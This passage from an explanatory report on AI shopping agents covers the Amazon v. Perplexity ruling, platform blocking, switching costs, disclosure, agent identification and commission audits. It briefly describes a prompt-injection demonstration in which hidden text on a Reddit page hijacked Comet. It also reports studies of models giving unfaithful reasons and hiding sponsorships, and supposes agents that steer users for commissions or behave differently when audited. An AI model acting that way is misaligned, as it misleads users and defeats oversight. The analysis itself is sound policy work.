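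On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a customer's permission to the agent did not override Amazon's refusal. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

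### Whether the user or Perplexity enters Amazon

The appeal depended on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps, which would look like this if Maya used Comet to shop on Amazon:

1. Maya tells the Assistant what to find.
2. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
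4. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. Her browser carries out the instruction and contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity argued that it therefore never entered Amazon's computers, and that the Assistant acted only at the user's direction. Amazon's lawyer replied at the hearing in June that the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut, so the user can't be the only one gaining access. One of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in, according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia.

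On 4 August 2026 the three judges cancelled the injunction against Perplexity. They started from the Supreme Court's definition of "access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which is entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a legal person, but receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers. On their reading, the user had gained access with the Assistant's help.

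The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and on Amazon's reading, people who used Comet could face prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the judges in that case focused on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had gained access. Power Ventures' own systems also caused messages to go out on Facebook directly, whereas Comet's requests came from the user's machine.

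The location of the computers is a questionable guide to who is responsible. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer who listened to the hearing, points out that Perplexity could have put a less powerful model on the user's own machine. The agent could then shop without a connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would probably object just as much. Conversely, a company could use someone's browser to send commands that person never asked for. The traffic would come from the user's computer, but the company would be directing it. The court's answer fits Maya's request for a washing machine well, but it would fit less well if an agent decided by itself that her old one needed replacing.

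The judges also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm. They thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

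### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling means that Amazon probably can't use these two statutes to stop Perplexity, but this is a prediction because the case has not gone to trial. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone, and the judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider contacts the shop directly, could still lead to liability under the same laws. The table applies the court's reasoning to four arrangements.

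| Arrangement | What contacts the shop | Hacking claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, with its model on Perplexity's servers | The user's own browser | Unlikely to succeed |
| A browser agent with its model on the user's machine | The user's own browser | Probably weaker still |
| Muse, with its browser on Meta's servers | A virtual computer in Meta's cloud | Open |
| "Buy with Pro" | Perplexity, through accounts it managed | Open, with a smaller role for the user |

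Muse is the most important of the open cases, since it places more orders than any other agent. Amazon could argue that Meta's computers enter its shop. Meta could reply that each user directs a virtual computer of their own. The Cablevision case would give that reply some support. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses the case in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court held that customers of a remote video recorder made the recordings because they pressed the button, although the company owned the equipment. That was a copyright case, so it wouldn't bind a court interpreting the word "access".

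Amazon can also turn to contract law. The judges said in a footnote that their decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ then lost under LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

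Contract claims could affect customers too. Maya agreed to Amazon's terms when she opened her account, so if those terms forbid her agent, she may be the one who breaks them. Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not responsible. He also doubts that people should have to check for permission before every visit to a website. Amazon may also have other claims against providers, including tortious interference (wrongly disrupting someone else's contract) and trespass to chattels (interfering with property such as a server).

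Amazon acted on the contract theory within two weeks of losing its bid for a rehearing. On 20 September it blocked Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns. Users saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. It accused the company of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If Amazon proves this, the factual basis of the August ruling could change.

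### Security, control and consumer choice

Amazon's strongest argument is security. An agent with access to an account can spend money, and an attacker can take control of the agent by planting text on a web page. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Comet. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and instructions hidden on it let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail. A similar attack could order goods from Amazon or post fake reviews.

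The post describes this as serious but no worse than the flaws that regularly appear in ordinary browsers, whose makers Amazon doesn't sue. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of security risk limited. But browser makers can usually repair such flaws, while no one yet has a complete defence against planted instructions. A shop therefore has good reason to ask how an agent stores passwords and what it can do without approval.

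Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but can't see them. Both statements could be true, because Meta's systems can hold a password that the model can't see.

Amazon also objects to agents that don't identify themselves. Yet browsers have long imitated one another, partly because sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. An agent that identifies itself is also easy to block. Providers would have more reason to identify their agents if sites then judged those agents by known rules. But according to eMarketer's *Amazon implements guardrails as AI agents threaten traffic, ad revenues*, Amazon's policy lets it bar agents at its "sole discretion". Amazon could therefore block an agent that identifies itself and passes every security test.

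Amazon's third concern is the shopping experience. Kaba complains that Comet may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. The experiments described earlier partly support this, since agents favour certain positions on a page and fall for misleading designs more often than people do. But the judges found the harm to Amazon abstract. They thought customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a poor purchase. A shop would still have to handle some of the returns.

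Amazon's own pages are not neutral either, because they carry sponsored listings. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue. Agents threaten marketplaces in general because they can go straight to a product and skip the sponsored listings (Practical Ecommerce, 2026), which is often what the user wants. The security risks are still real, but the advertising money gives Amazon a reason to prefer a ban to a safety standard that rivals could meet.

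The two companies also disagree about what an agent resembles. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity says that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Comet seems more like a friend Maya sends out with a shopping list, because she has her own Amazon account and pays Amazon directly. The delivery app is a better comparison for an agent whose provider takes a cut of each order. Amazon's principle would also apply to its own "Buy for Me" agent, which shops on other retailers' sites.

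Defenders of user control worry that Amazon's argument would let a site's terms dictate what software its visitors use. A site could then forbid ad blockers and sue a browser maker that includes one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose technical account of Comet the judges called the clearest, says that large companies too often use the CFAA against developers of helpful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed the ruling as a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study platforms.

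The comparison with ad blockers has limits, because an ad blocker changes what users see, while a shopping agent can commit them to a payment. That difference justifies security requirements and checks on orders, but not excluding an agent for ignoring advertisements.

### eBay's ban and the shops' own agents

Like Amazon, eBay restricts agents. Its ban took effect on 20 February 2026 and covers "buy-for-me" agents and bots that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. If eBay applies the rule as worded, Maya's agent might still fill her basket and leave her to place the order. She would save time searching but would have to be present to buy, which matters if an auction ends at 3 a.m.

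A rule requiring a person to review orders has a clearer purpose than a ban at the shop's sole discretion, because the reviewer may catch mistakes. But eBay is also building its own shopping agent. If that agent could buy without review while others could not, eBay would be using a safety rule to protect its own product.

Amazon, too, promotes its own agents. Modern Retail (2025) reported that it had already blocked the tool ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from web pages. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, told the publication that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not "the back end of the internet". The ban protects Amazon from comparison with other shops as well as from badly built software. A customer who wants an agent on Amazon may have to use Amazon's own, and Amazon has no reason to make that agent check whether another shop is cheaper.

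### The agent provider as gatekeeper

When an agent does gain access to a platform, its provider takes over some of the platform's power. The provider decides which shops the agent visits, how it ranks what it finds and which payment services it supports. Small retailers may gain from this. If Maya's agent searches the whole web, a shop in Leeds with a good washing machine no longer needs a prominent place on Amazon, but it does need the agent to visit its site and interpret its pages correctly.

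The provider can leave out a retailer for honest reasons, such as a broken checkout or a history of fraud. But the retailer may not know why its orders have stopped, or whether the agent considered its products. When a good option is left out, Maya's purchase is also more likely to depend on a commission, as the earlier example with machine C showed.

Providers could charge retailers for priority in an agent's search even if they never let commissions affect the score. Suppose that two retailers sell equally good washing machines and each makes a £40 profit per machine. One provider's users buy 100 of these machines a month, split evenly between the two retailers. The provider then offers priority for £10 an order, which means its agent will check paying retailers first and stop when it finds a suitable machine. The table shows the first retailer's monthly profit.

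| | The rival doesn't pay | The rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer doesn't pay | £2,000 | £0 |
| The retailer pays | £3,000 | £1,500 |

The retailer earns more by paying, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both pay, and each ends up £500 a month worse off than if neither had paid. The provider collects £1,000 a month, and the two shops sell no extra machines. The retailers will probably try to recover some of the fee through higher prices.

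A third retailer sells the same machine for £32 less but makes only £8 on it, so it can't afford the £10. The agent finds a suitable machine before it reaches this retailer, and Maya pays £32 more than she needed to. A provider could truthfully say that it never ranks a product higher because of a payment, since the cheapest offer was never in the ranking.

A provider with its own shop can favour itself without charging for priority. It can check its own stock first, or share data with its own agent that it withholds from other agents.

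### How an agent's memory makes it harder to leave

Users can discipline a provider by switching to another, as long as switching is easy. Changing search engines takes a minute, but a personal AI agent accumulates information that its replacement would lack. After a year, Maya's agent may have stored the width of the gap under her worktop, the brands she has returned and the amount she spends on her nephew's birthday. It may also hold her delivery addresses, spending limits and half-finished tasks. She would have to give a new agent all this information again, and it would make some mistakes while it learned.

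These switching costs determine how badly a provider can treat a user before she leaves. Suppose Maya makes 40 purchases a year through her agent, and changing to an unbiased one would cost her £60 in time and early mistakes. Over one year, switching is worthwhile only if her present agent's bias costs her more than £1.50 per purchase (£60 ÷ 40). Her provider could take slightly less than that on each purchase and keep her, even if she knew about it.

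If she could take the agent's memory with her and cut the cost of switching to £10, the limit would fall to 25p. It would also fall if she looked further ahead, since £60 spread over three years' purchases comes to 50p each. But most users can't see what a bias costs them, so in practice a provider may be able to take more.

Platforms also benefit from holding their customers' shopping history. Amazon's own agent uses this history, while an outside agent has to start with what the customer tells it. Amazon complains that outside agents show people products without considering their history. Letting customers give that history to an agent of their choice would address much of this complaint.

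### Portability and interoperability

Data portability means that a person can take a copy of their data from one service to another. Data protection law in the EU and the UK already gives people a limited right to do this. The right covers data they have provided, including records of their activity on a service, but generally not what a company has inferred from those records. Maya could ask for her past orders, but perhaps not for the agent's conclusion that she will pay £50 more for a quiet machine, even though that conclusion may be the most useful part of its memory.

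Interoperability means that services from different companies can work together continuously. For shopping agents, this could be a standard connection that lets any agent meeting published conditions search a shop, place an order and start a return. Educated Guesswork explains how a shop can give outside software direct access to its catalogue and let the user decide how to display it. Amazon offers such access to its affiliates, sites that earn commission by sending it customers, but its terms forbid them to imitate its shopping app.

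An agent such as Comet can also use a shop's web pages as a person would, without the shop's agreement. This keeps shops from vetoing new agents, but it exposes the agent to every misleading button on the page and often requires it to act with the customer's full account powers. With a standard connection, a shop could instead issue a narrow permission, such as one order of up to £450 before Friday. But the shop could also leave its best discounts out of the data it supplies, so users would be safer if agents kept the ordinary web pages as a fallback.

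| Remedy | What Maya gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Export of the agent's memory | A new agent starts with her needs and past purchases | A thief or fraudster who gets the file learns everything at once |
| A live link between two agents | Both work from the same current information | Two companies hold the data, and deleting it becomes harder |
| Standard access to shops | She can use any agent that meets the conditions | A stolen permission lets someone else place orders |
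| Transfer of spending limits and payment permissions | She doesn't have to set them up again | The old agent keeps a permission that she thought she had cancelled |

The privacy risks are larger for agents than for most services. A seller would learn much more from a full memory file than from the bargaining that revealed information about buyers in Alavi and Nozari's experiment. The file may also contain facts about people who never agreed to the transfer, such as the nephew's address or a friend's illness mentioned in an email. An export tool should therefore let Maya choose what to move, and a shopping agent rarely needs the contents of her inbox.

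Britain has already dealt with a similar problem in banking. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords and log in as them. In 2017, the CMA required the nine largest banks to adopt open banking. Customers can now let an authorised company see an account or start a payment through a standard connection, without sharing their password, and can withdraw permission later.

The same approach would reduce the risk from agents that store shop passwords, but somebody would have to decide which companies qualify. If the checks are too light, fraudsters will qualify. Expensive checks would favour Meta and Google over start-ups and consumer groups. A common standard would also take more work for shops than for banks, because banks hold fairly uniform records while shops differ in how they describe products, delivery and returns. Senator Warner's draft bill would set its own access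 rules.

### Whether agents disperse power or move it

Agents can weaken a marketplace's hold on its customers. Most agent orders now go through shops' ordinary web pages, which lets many retailers sell to agents without building a special connection. If more people started their shopping with an agent, these retailers would depend less on advertising within a marketplace.

They would depend more on a few agent providers. One common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds the squares of companies' market shares. For the agent orders that Forter counted in late November, the percentage shares of Muse, Grok, ChatGPT and Google's agents give

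53² + 19² + 18² + 4² = 3,510

American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is calculated from firms' market shares, is above 1,800. A shopper who distrusts Amazon's ranking can look at another shop's, but a user whose agent searches every shop sees only one ranking covering them all.

For now, this power affects a small part of shopping. Based on Stripe's figures, a typical retailer would lose about 0.03% of its sales if it lost Muse. If agents handled a fifth of all purchases and Muse kept its share of agent purchases, the retailer would lose more than 10%. A retailer with thin margins would then find it hard to refuse whatever Meta asked for.

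Large platforms and large providers may also make deals with each other. Amazon has kept Muse out but could later admit it in return for a fee, a share of the data or a promise to show sponsored products. Swipe Insight reports that Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, although TechSpot lists OpenAI's agents among those that Amazon is working to block. Such private deals would give users more shops but fewer agents to choose from, because a small provider has little to offer Amazon. They could also bring back the sponsored listings that people used an agent to avoid.

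On present evidence, agents are shifting power from platforms to providers more than they are spreading it more widely, though the largest platforms can still keep agents out. The providers' position is not yet secure. Muse's share of agent orders rose from zero to more than half in under three months, which suggests that another newcomer could overtake it. That will become harder as agents store more information about their users. Someone who started using Muse in September would lose little by leaving in December, but after five years she might lose a detailed record of how her household runs.

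## What must be disclosed, and to whom

The company that runs an agent knows more about a purchase than anyone else involved. It can see which machines Maya's agent considered, which sellers pay commission and what instructions the agent followed. Maya sees the machine the agent picked and perhaps a reason. The shop receives an order that could have come from her or from software, and a regulator usually sees nothing until somebody complains. Each of the three needs different parts of the company's information.

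| Audience | What it needs to know | What it can do with this | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The agent's limits, who pays its provider, and why it chose this option | Refuse the purchase, change her instructions or switch agents | Check that the stated reason is the real one, or spot a bias that shows only across many purchases |
| The merchant or platform | That an agent is acting, which company runs it and what the user has allowed | Apply its rules for agents, stop suspicious orders and contact the provider | Tell whether the agent is loyal to its user |
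| A regulator or court | Records of instructions, permissions, options, payments and actions | Reconstruct a disputed purchase, compare thousands of others and impose penalties | Examine anything that nobody recorded |

### What the user should learn

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives an example close to Maya's case, a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched, how it ranks the results, any links with suppliers and any particular limitations. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, even if another company designed the agent.

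Maya's agent could meet most of this in three sentences: "I compared machines at six shops. A seventh doesn't admit AI agents, so I haven't seen its prices. The seller of machine B pays us £43 if you buy it." The second sentence is unusually useful. The agent can't describe machine C, but it can name the site that refused it. Maya could then open that site herself and find C, which is worth £20 more to her than A.

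EU law already has rules on explaining rankings. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) thinks two of them, in the Consumer Rights Directive and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, probably extend to agents' recommendations because their wording doesn't depend on the technology. The Digital Services Act has further transparency rules, but they may apply only if an agent counts as an online platform. Busch also points to model rules from the European Law Institute that would require providers to disclose potential conflicts of interest. These rules are a template for legislators and don't bind anyone yet.

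The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and cover AI agents that act on people's behalf. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), influencers would have to label every paid communication "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". A similar rule for shopping agents would require providers to disclose their sales commission beside each recommendation, and one line in the terms of service would not be enough. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply a year after it came into force.

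### Notices that only software reads

These rules mostly assume that a person reads the notice. European law, for example, requires a clearly labelled button for placing an order that commits someone to pay, and another for withdrawing from a contract. Busch points out that an agent connected to a shop through a commerce protocol never encounters a button or a prominent warning. An agent that uses the ordinary web page does encounter them, but Maya still doesn't see them. Even if the shop states plainly that delivery stops at the front door, she may not find out until the van has left.

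An agent can also read all of the long standard terms that people struggle with, and pass on the one that matters to a woman who lives on the third floor. Busch therefore suggests that the law could require sellers to provide more information than it does now, in a form that software can process. Shared protocols could make some of this information compulsory, an approach Busch calls "compliance by protocol". For instance, a checkout might reject any offer that leaves the cancellation period blank. Busch also suggests a "withdrawal API", a standard command that an agent could use to cancel a contract, alongside the withdrawal button for people.

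Free text in such a notice would give sellers another place to plant instructions for the agent, so fixed fields with a limited set of values are safer. A larger problem is that an agent that filters notices for Maya can leave out inconvenient ones. A provider that earns money from sponsored listings has a reason to have its agent drop the word "sponsored" from its summary. The agent can handle most disclosures, but the price, any commission and any unusual restriction on returns should therefore reach Maya herself, in wording the agent can't cut.

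### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that changed the choice. It can be accurate about the product and still be unfaithful. For example, an agent might say "I chose B because it is quiet" when machine B is quiet but the agent would have chosen A without the commission.

Nobody can judge from a single answer what influenced an agent's choice. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop and told each model to explain its main criteria, how every product performed on them and why the winner was superior. The models complied, yet moving a product up one row still changed its chances considerably. Someone who read an explanation about price and ratings could not have known that the product might have lost if it had been in the bottom row. The researchers did not test whether the explanations mentioned position.

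Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

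Those models are now old, and the test used exam questions rather than shopping tasks. But it examined the models' written reasoning, which is usually fuller than the sentence or two a shopper gets. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, published in 2026, newer models also often hid a sponsorship disclosed in their instructions.

Stated reasons are still useful for catching misunderstandings. If the agent writes that it compared noise on the spin cycle, Maya can reply that she meant the wash cycle. But stated reasons are poor evidence that a commission had no effect. A provider could give her better evidence by running the choice again without the commission data and reporting whether the answer changed. A single repeat could mislead because models vary from one run to the next, but many repeats would avoid that problem.

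### How an agent can identify itself to a shop

Under British guidance, a business should disclose that it is using an AI agent when that might affect a customer's decisions. The guidance doesn't cover a customer's agent contacting a business, which is the situation Amazon complained about with Comet. A browser's user-agent string can't establish whether a visitor is an AI agent, because any software can copy the string.

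Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are developing a stronger method at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Their draft, described by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works like this:

1. The provider creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address.
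2. When the agent contacts a shop, it adds a signature made with the private key, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. If it does, the shop can connect the request to that address and apply whatever policy it has for that agent.

An agent that uses this method can still present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly, because the signature identifies it separately. That would remove one of the practical excuses for passing as an ordinary browser.

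A valid signature shows only that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Their draft doesn't cover the user's identity or what she has delegated. In its basic form, the signature covers the shop's address but not the contents of the order, so it doesn't show whether the agent asked for one washing machine or three. The agent can cover the contents too by adding a digest, which is a kind of fingerprint of them. If a thief steals the private key, the provider can withdraw the matching public key, but shops may accept the thief's signatures until their saved copies of the public key expire.

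Signing is voluntary, and an unsigned request proves nothing about who sent it. An explainer on a personal website, *web-bot-auth*, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel can check such signatures for the sites they serve.

The payment networks want to tell merchants more. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature and adds whether the agent is browsing or buying and whether the shop already knows the customer. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar* reports that the signature can also carry limits on spending and on the types of shop the agent may use. These limits would help a merchant refuse an order that Maya never allowed.

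But buyers have reason to keep their spending limits from sellers. If Maya's agent shows a seller a signed permission to spend up to £450, the seller learns what she is prepared to pay and, if it can adjust its prices, has less reason to offer her a machine at £380. The payment network could check the limit itself and tell the seller only whether the payment is within it.

### Registries of agents

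A signature connects an agent to a web address, but the shop may still not know who runs the agent or what it is for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes to help with registries, each a list of links to "agent cards". A card can give the agent's name, a contact address, its purpose, how often it will probably visit and where to find its keys. One field shows whether a user started the request or the software is scanning the web on its own. A shop could use that field to admit Maya's agent and slow down a crawler that copies the whole catalogue. One of the three engineers works for Amazon and the other two work for Cloudflare.

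The agents' operators fill in the cards themselves, and every field is optional. The draft warns that malicious actors may list properties that aren't theirs. The cards also have no field for commissions, so a shop or a consumer group could look up how to complain about an agent but not who pays commissions on its choices.

Other registries vet agents before listing them. Visa vets an agent before issuing it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, so its list of approved agents is in effect a private registry. In the US, Senator Warner's bill would create a federal one, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Vetting makes an entry more informative but also gives the registrar power over access. If most shops admitted only agents on Visa's list, a start-up without Visa's approval would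 struggle to sell its agent. Several competing registries with published criteria would reduce that risk but create more work for shops.

### Logs of instructions, permissions and actions

Registries describe an agent in general. To find out what happened in one purchase, a court needs a log. A short one for Maya's washing machine might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 19:02 | Maya asks for a quiet washing machine under £450; the agent must ask before paying |
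| 19:03 | One retailer refuses access |
| 19:04 | The agent compares A and B; the ranking system receives the £43 commission on B |
| 19:05 | The agent recommends B and gives noise as the reason |
| 19:11 | Maya approves B at £430 |

Each line is relevant to a different complaint. The first and last lines would settle whether the agent exceeded its permission. The 19:04 entry would interest a regulator most, because it shows that information about the commission reached the part of the system that ranked the machines. A provider has little reason to show the user that entry.

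In Britain, the DRCF reports that the ICO's data protection rules require traceable logs. Providers and deployers should be able to use these logs to explain decisions to people, and the ICO wants organisations to record the reasons for decisions. The CMA expects businesses to have processes for monitoring their agents, with someone suitably experienced regularly reviewing the results. These expectations don't provide a standard list of what a shopping agent must record. Some products already offer some of these records, such as the audit trail in Muse and the signed mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol.

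Companies that responded to the DRCF's consultation said that monitoring every step is impractical when several agents work together, and they preferred to focus on outcomes. They are right that there is a lot to monitor, since one purchase may involve hundreds of page views. But a court couldn't tell from outcomes alone which company's agent made a mistake, and the DRCF expects consumers to have trouble working out whom to complain to. It suggests that "transparency agents" might one day track the transactions between other agents, although someone would have to check those agents too.

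The provider usually writes the log, so it can leave things out. That is harder when other parties hold copies. If the card network has a signed record of the £430 payment, the provider can't later claim that Maya approved £380. But even a complete and accurate log shows only that the ranking system received the commission as an input, not whether the agent would have chosen A without it.

### A randomised audit

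An experiment can answer that question. Suppose that a regulator tests an agent with its provider's cooperation. The tester sends 1,000 identical requests for a quiet washing machine under £450 and stops each one before payment. Every request starts a fresh session, so that earlier ones can't affect it, and the products and prices stay the same throughout. In a random half of the requests, the provider's systems attach a commission to machine B. These are the invented results:

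| | Commission on B | No commission |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 |
| Times the agent chose B | 210 | 150 |
| Share | 42% | 30% |

The estimated effect of the commission is 42 − 30 = 12 percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance even if the agent ignored commissions, because models don't give the same answer every time. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one such audit to the next:

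√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 500 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.030, or 3 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a range of about 6 to 18 points. If the tester repeated the whole audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval lies well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

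The two halves differ only in the commission, so the commission caused about 60 of the 210 choices of B, although the tester can't tell which 60. A commission doesn't make a machine quieter or cheaper, so this is steering as defined earlier. The provider can't rebut the finding by giving a plausible explanation for each of the 210 choices. The tester didn't need to understand how the model works to show this.

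The result doesn't measure harm to buyers. If all 60 buyers would otherwise have had machine A and valued the machines as Maya does, each lost £30, for a total of £1,800, or £3.60 for each of the 500 requests. If A and B suited them equally well, they lost nothing. The audit also can't show what the provider intended, since a model may respond to commission data that its designers never meant it to use.

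A result of zero would be harder to interpret. The shops in the test might include machine C, which can hide the bias, so the tester should repeat the audit with different products missing. If the provider had trained its agent on past revenue, the agent might have learned to prefer brands that used to pay. The agent would then choose B equally often in both halves, and the comparison would miss the effect. Small effects take far more requests to detect. If the tester observed a rise from 30% to 32%, the interval would exclude zero only with about 8,200 requests.

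Fresh sessions also have no memory of a user, so the audit would miss an agent that steers people according to what it knows about them. A dishonest provider might detect the test and stop the steering until it ends, much as Volkswagen's engine software cut emissions during official tests. Testers could make detection harder by varying the wording and timing of requests and using accounts with realistic histories. The audit would also need human participants to measure persuasion, because an agent can compile a fair shortlist and then talk Maya into choosing B.

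Researchers outside the company can randomise what an agent sees on a page they control, as Allouah and colleagues did, but they can't normally attach a commission inside the provider's systems. To do that, a regulator would need the provider's cooperation or a legal power to demand it. The CMA's guidance recommends A/B testing, which uses the same kind of comparison, as one way for businesses to check an agent before they deploy it, but it doesn't specifically recommend testing commissions.

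### The case against relying on disclosure

Critics of disclosure point out that people don't read notices. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. People who use an agent to save time on shopping seem unlikely to read more.

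Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers examined a jar of coins closely and advised people who had seen it only briefly on its value. Some advisers earned more if the other person overestimated the value. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict exaggerated more than those who did not disclose it. The people they advised allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, so they made worse estimates than people who were not told of the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers felt entitled to exaggerate more once they had given a warning.

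That experiment was on people, and it is unclear whether a model would respond to a disclosure in the same way. But the managers who decide how much weight the ranking gives to commission are people, and they may feel freer to increase that weight once a notice is in place. A disclosure can also give a company a legal argument that the user accepted the bias. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the civil liberties campaign group European Digital Rights, complains more broadly in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the European Commission's proposal leaves too much of the work of dealing with online manipulation to users.

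These criticisms apply more strongly to notices that expect Maya to protect herself than to disclosure to people with the time and skill to use it. In The Regulatory Review, Bartholomew and Becher propose "algorithmic nutrition labels" that would show which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weights its recommendations. Independent auditors would verify the labels. Most shoppers might never read them, but journalists and consumer groups would, and a false label would give regulators definite grounds to act against the company. The labels could also include audit results, such as "a commission raises the chance that this agent picks a product by 12 percentage points", which is far more informative than "we may earn a commission".

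Even with a label like that, the provider could still steer users, so disclosure works better as a way to detect breaches of a duty of loyalty than as a substitute for that duty.

### The privacy cost of identification and records

Any tool for checking an agent can also expose its user to tracking. Meunier and Major warn that sites could use a signing key tied to one person to track her, so they recommend keys that represent a company or a type of agent. They also advise against long-lived identifiers where possible. While Maya is comparing prices, a shop needs to know only that its visitor is "Muse, acting for a customer", which is enough to apply its rules for Muse. It needs her name and address only when she orders.

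Visa's approach goes further, because it links an authenticated consumer to the agent and to the payment credential. That makes fraud harder, and a customer who has already paid by card has given up most of her anonymity. The loss of privacy would be greater if shops began to demand the same link from agents that were only browsing. Looking for a pregnancy test or a divorce lawyer would then create a record linked to the user, which most people can now avoid.

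Logs create a similar conflict within data protection law. The ICO requires traceable records, but the principle of data minimisation allows organisations to use only the personal data they need. The provider could satisfy both by keeping Maya's full log until her right to return or claim for the machine expires, then deleting her messages and keeping only the machines compared, the commissions and the choice. Investigators could still use that record to examine the ranking.

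The encrypted version of Muse that Meta has announced would stop hackers, advertisers and Meta itself from reading a user's log, but it would also stop regulators. Maya could hand over her own log in a dispute, but no one could look for a pattern across a million purchases unless Meta kept separate, anonymous statistics on commissions and choices.

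## Authority and consent

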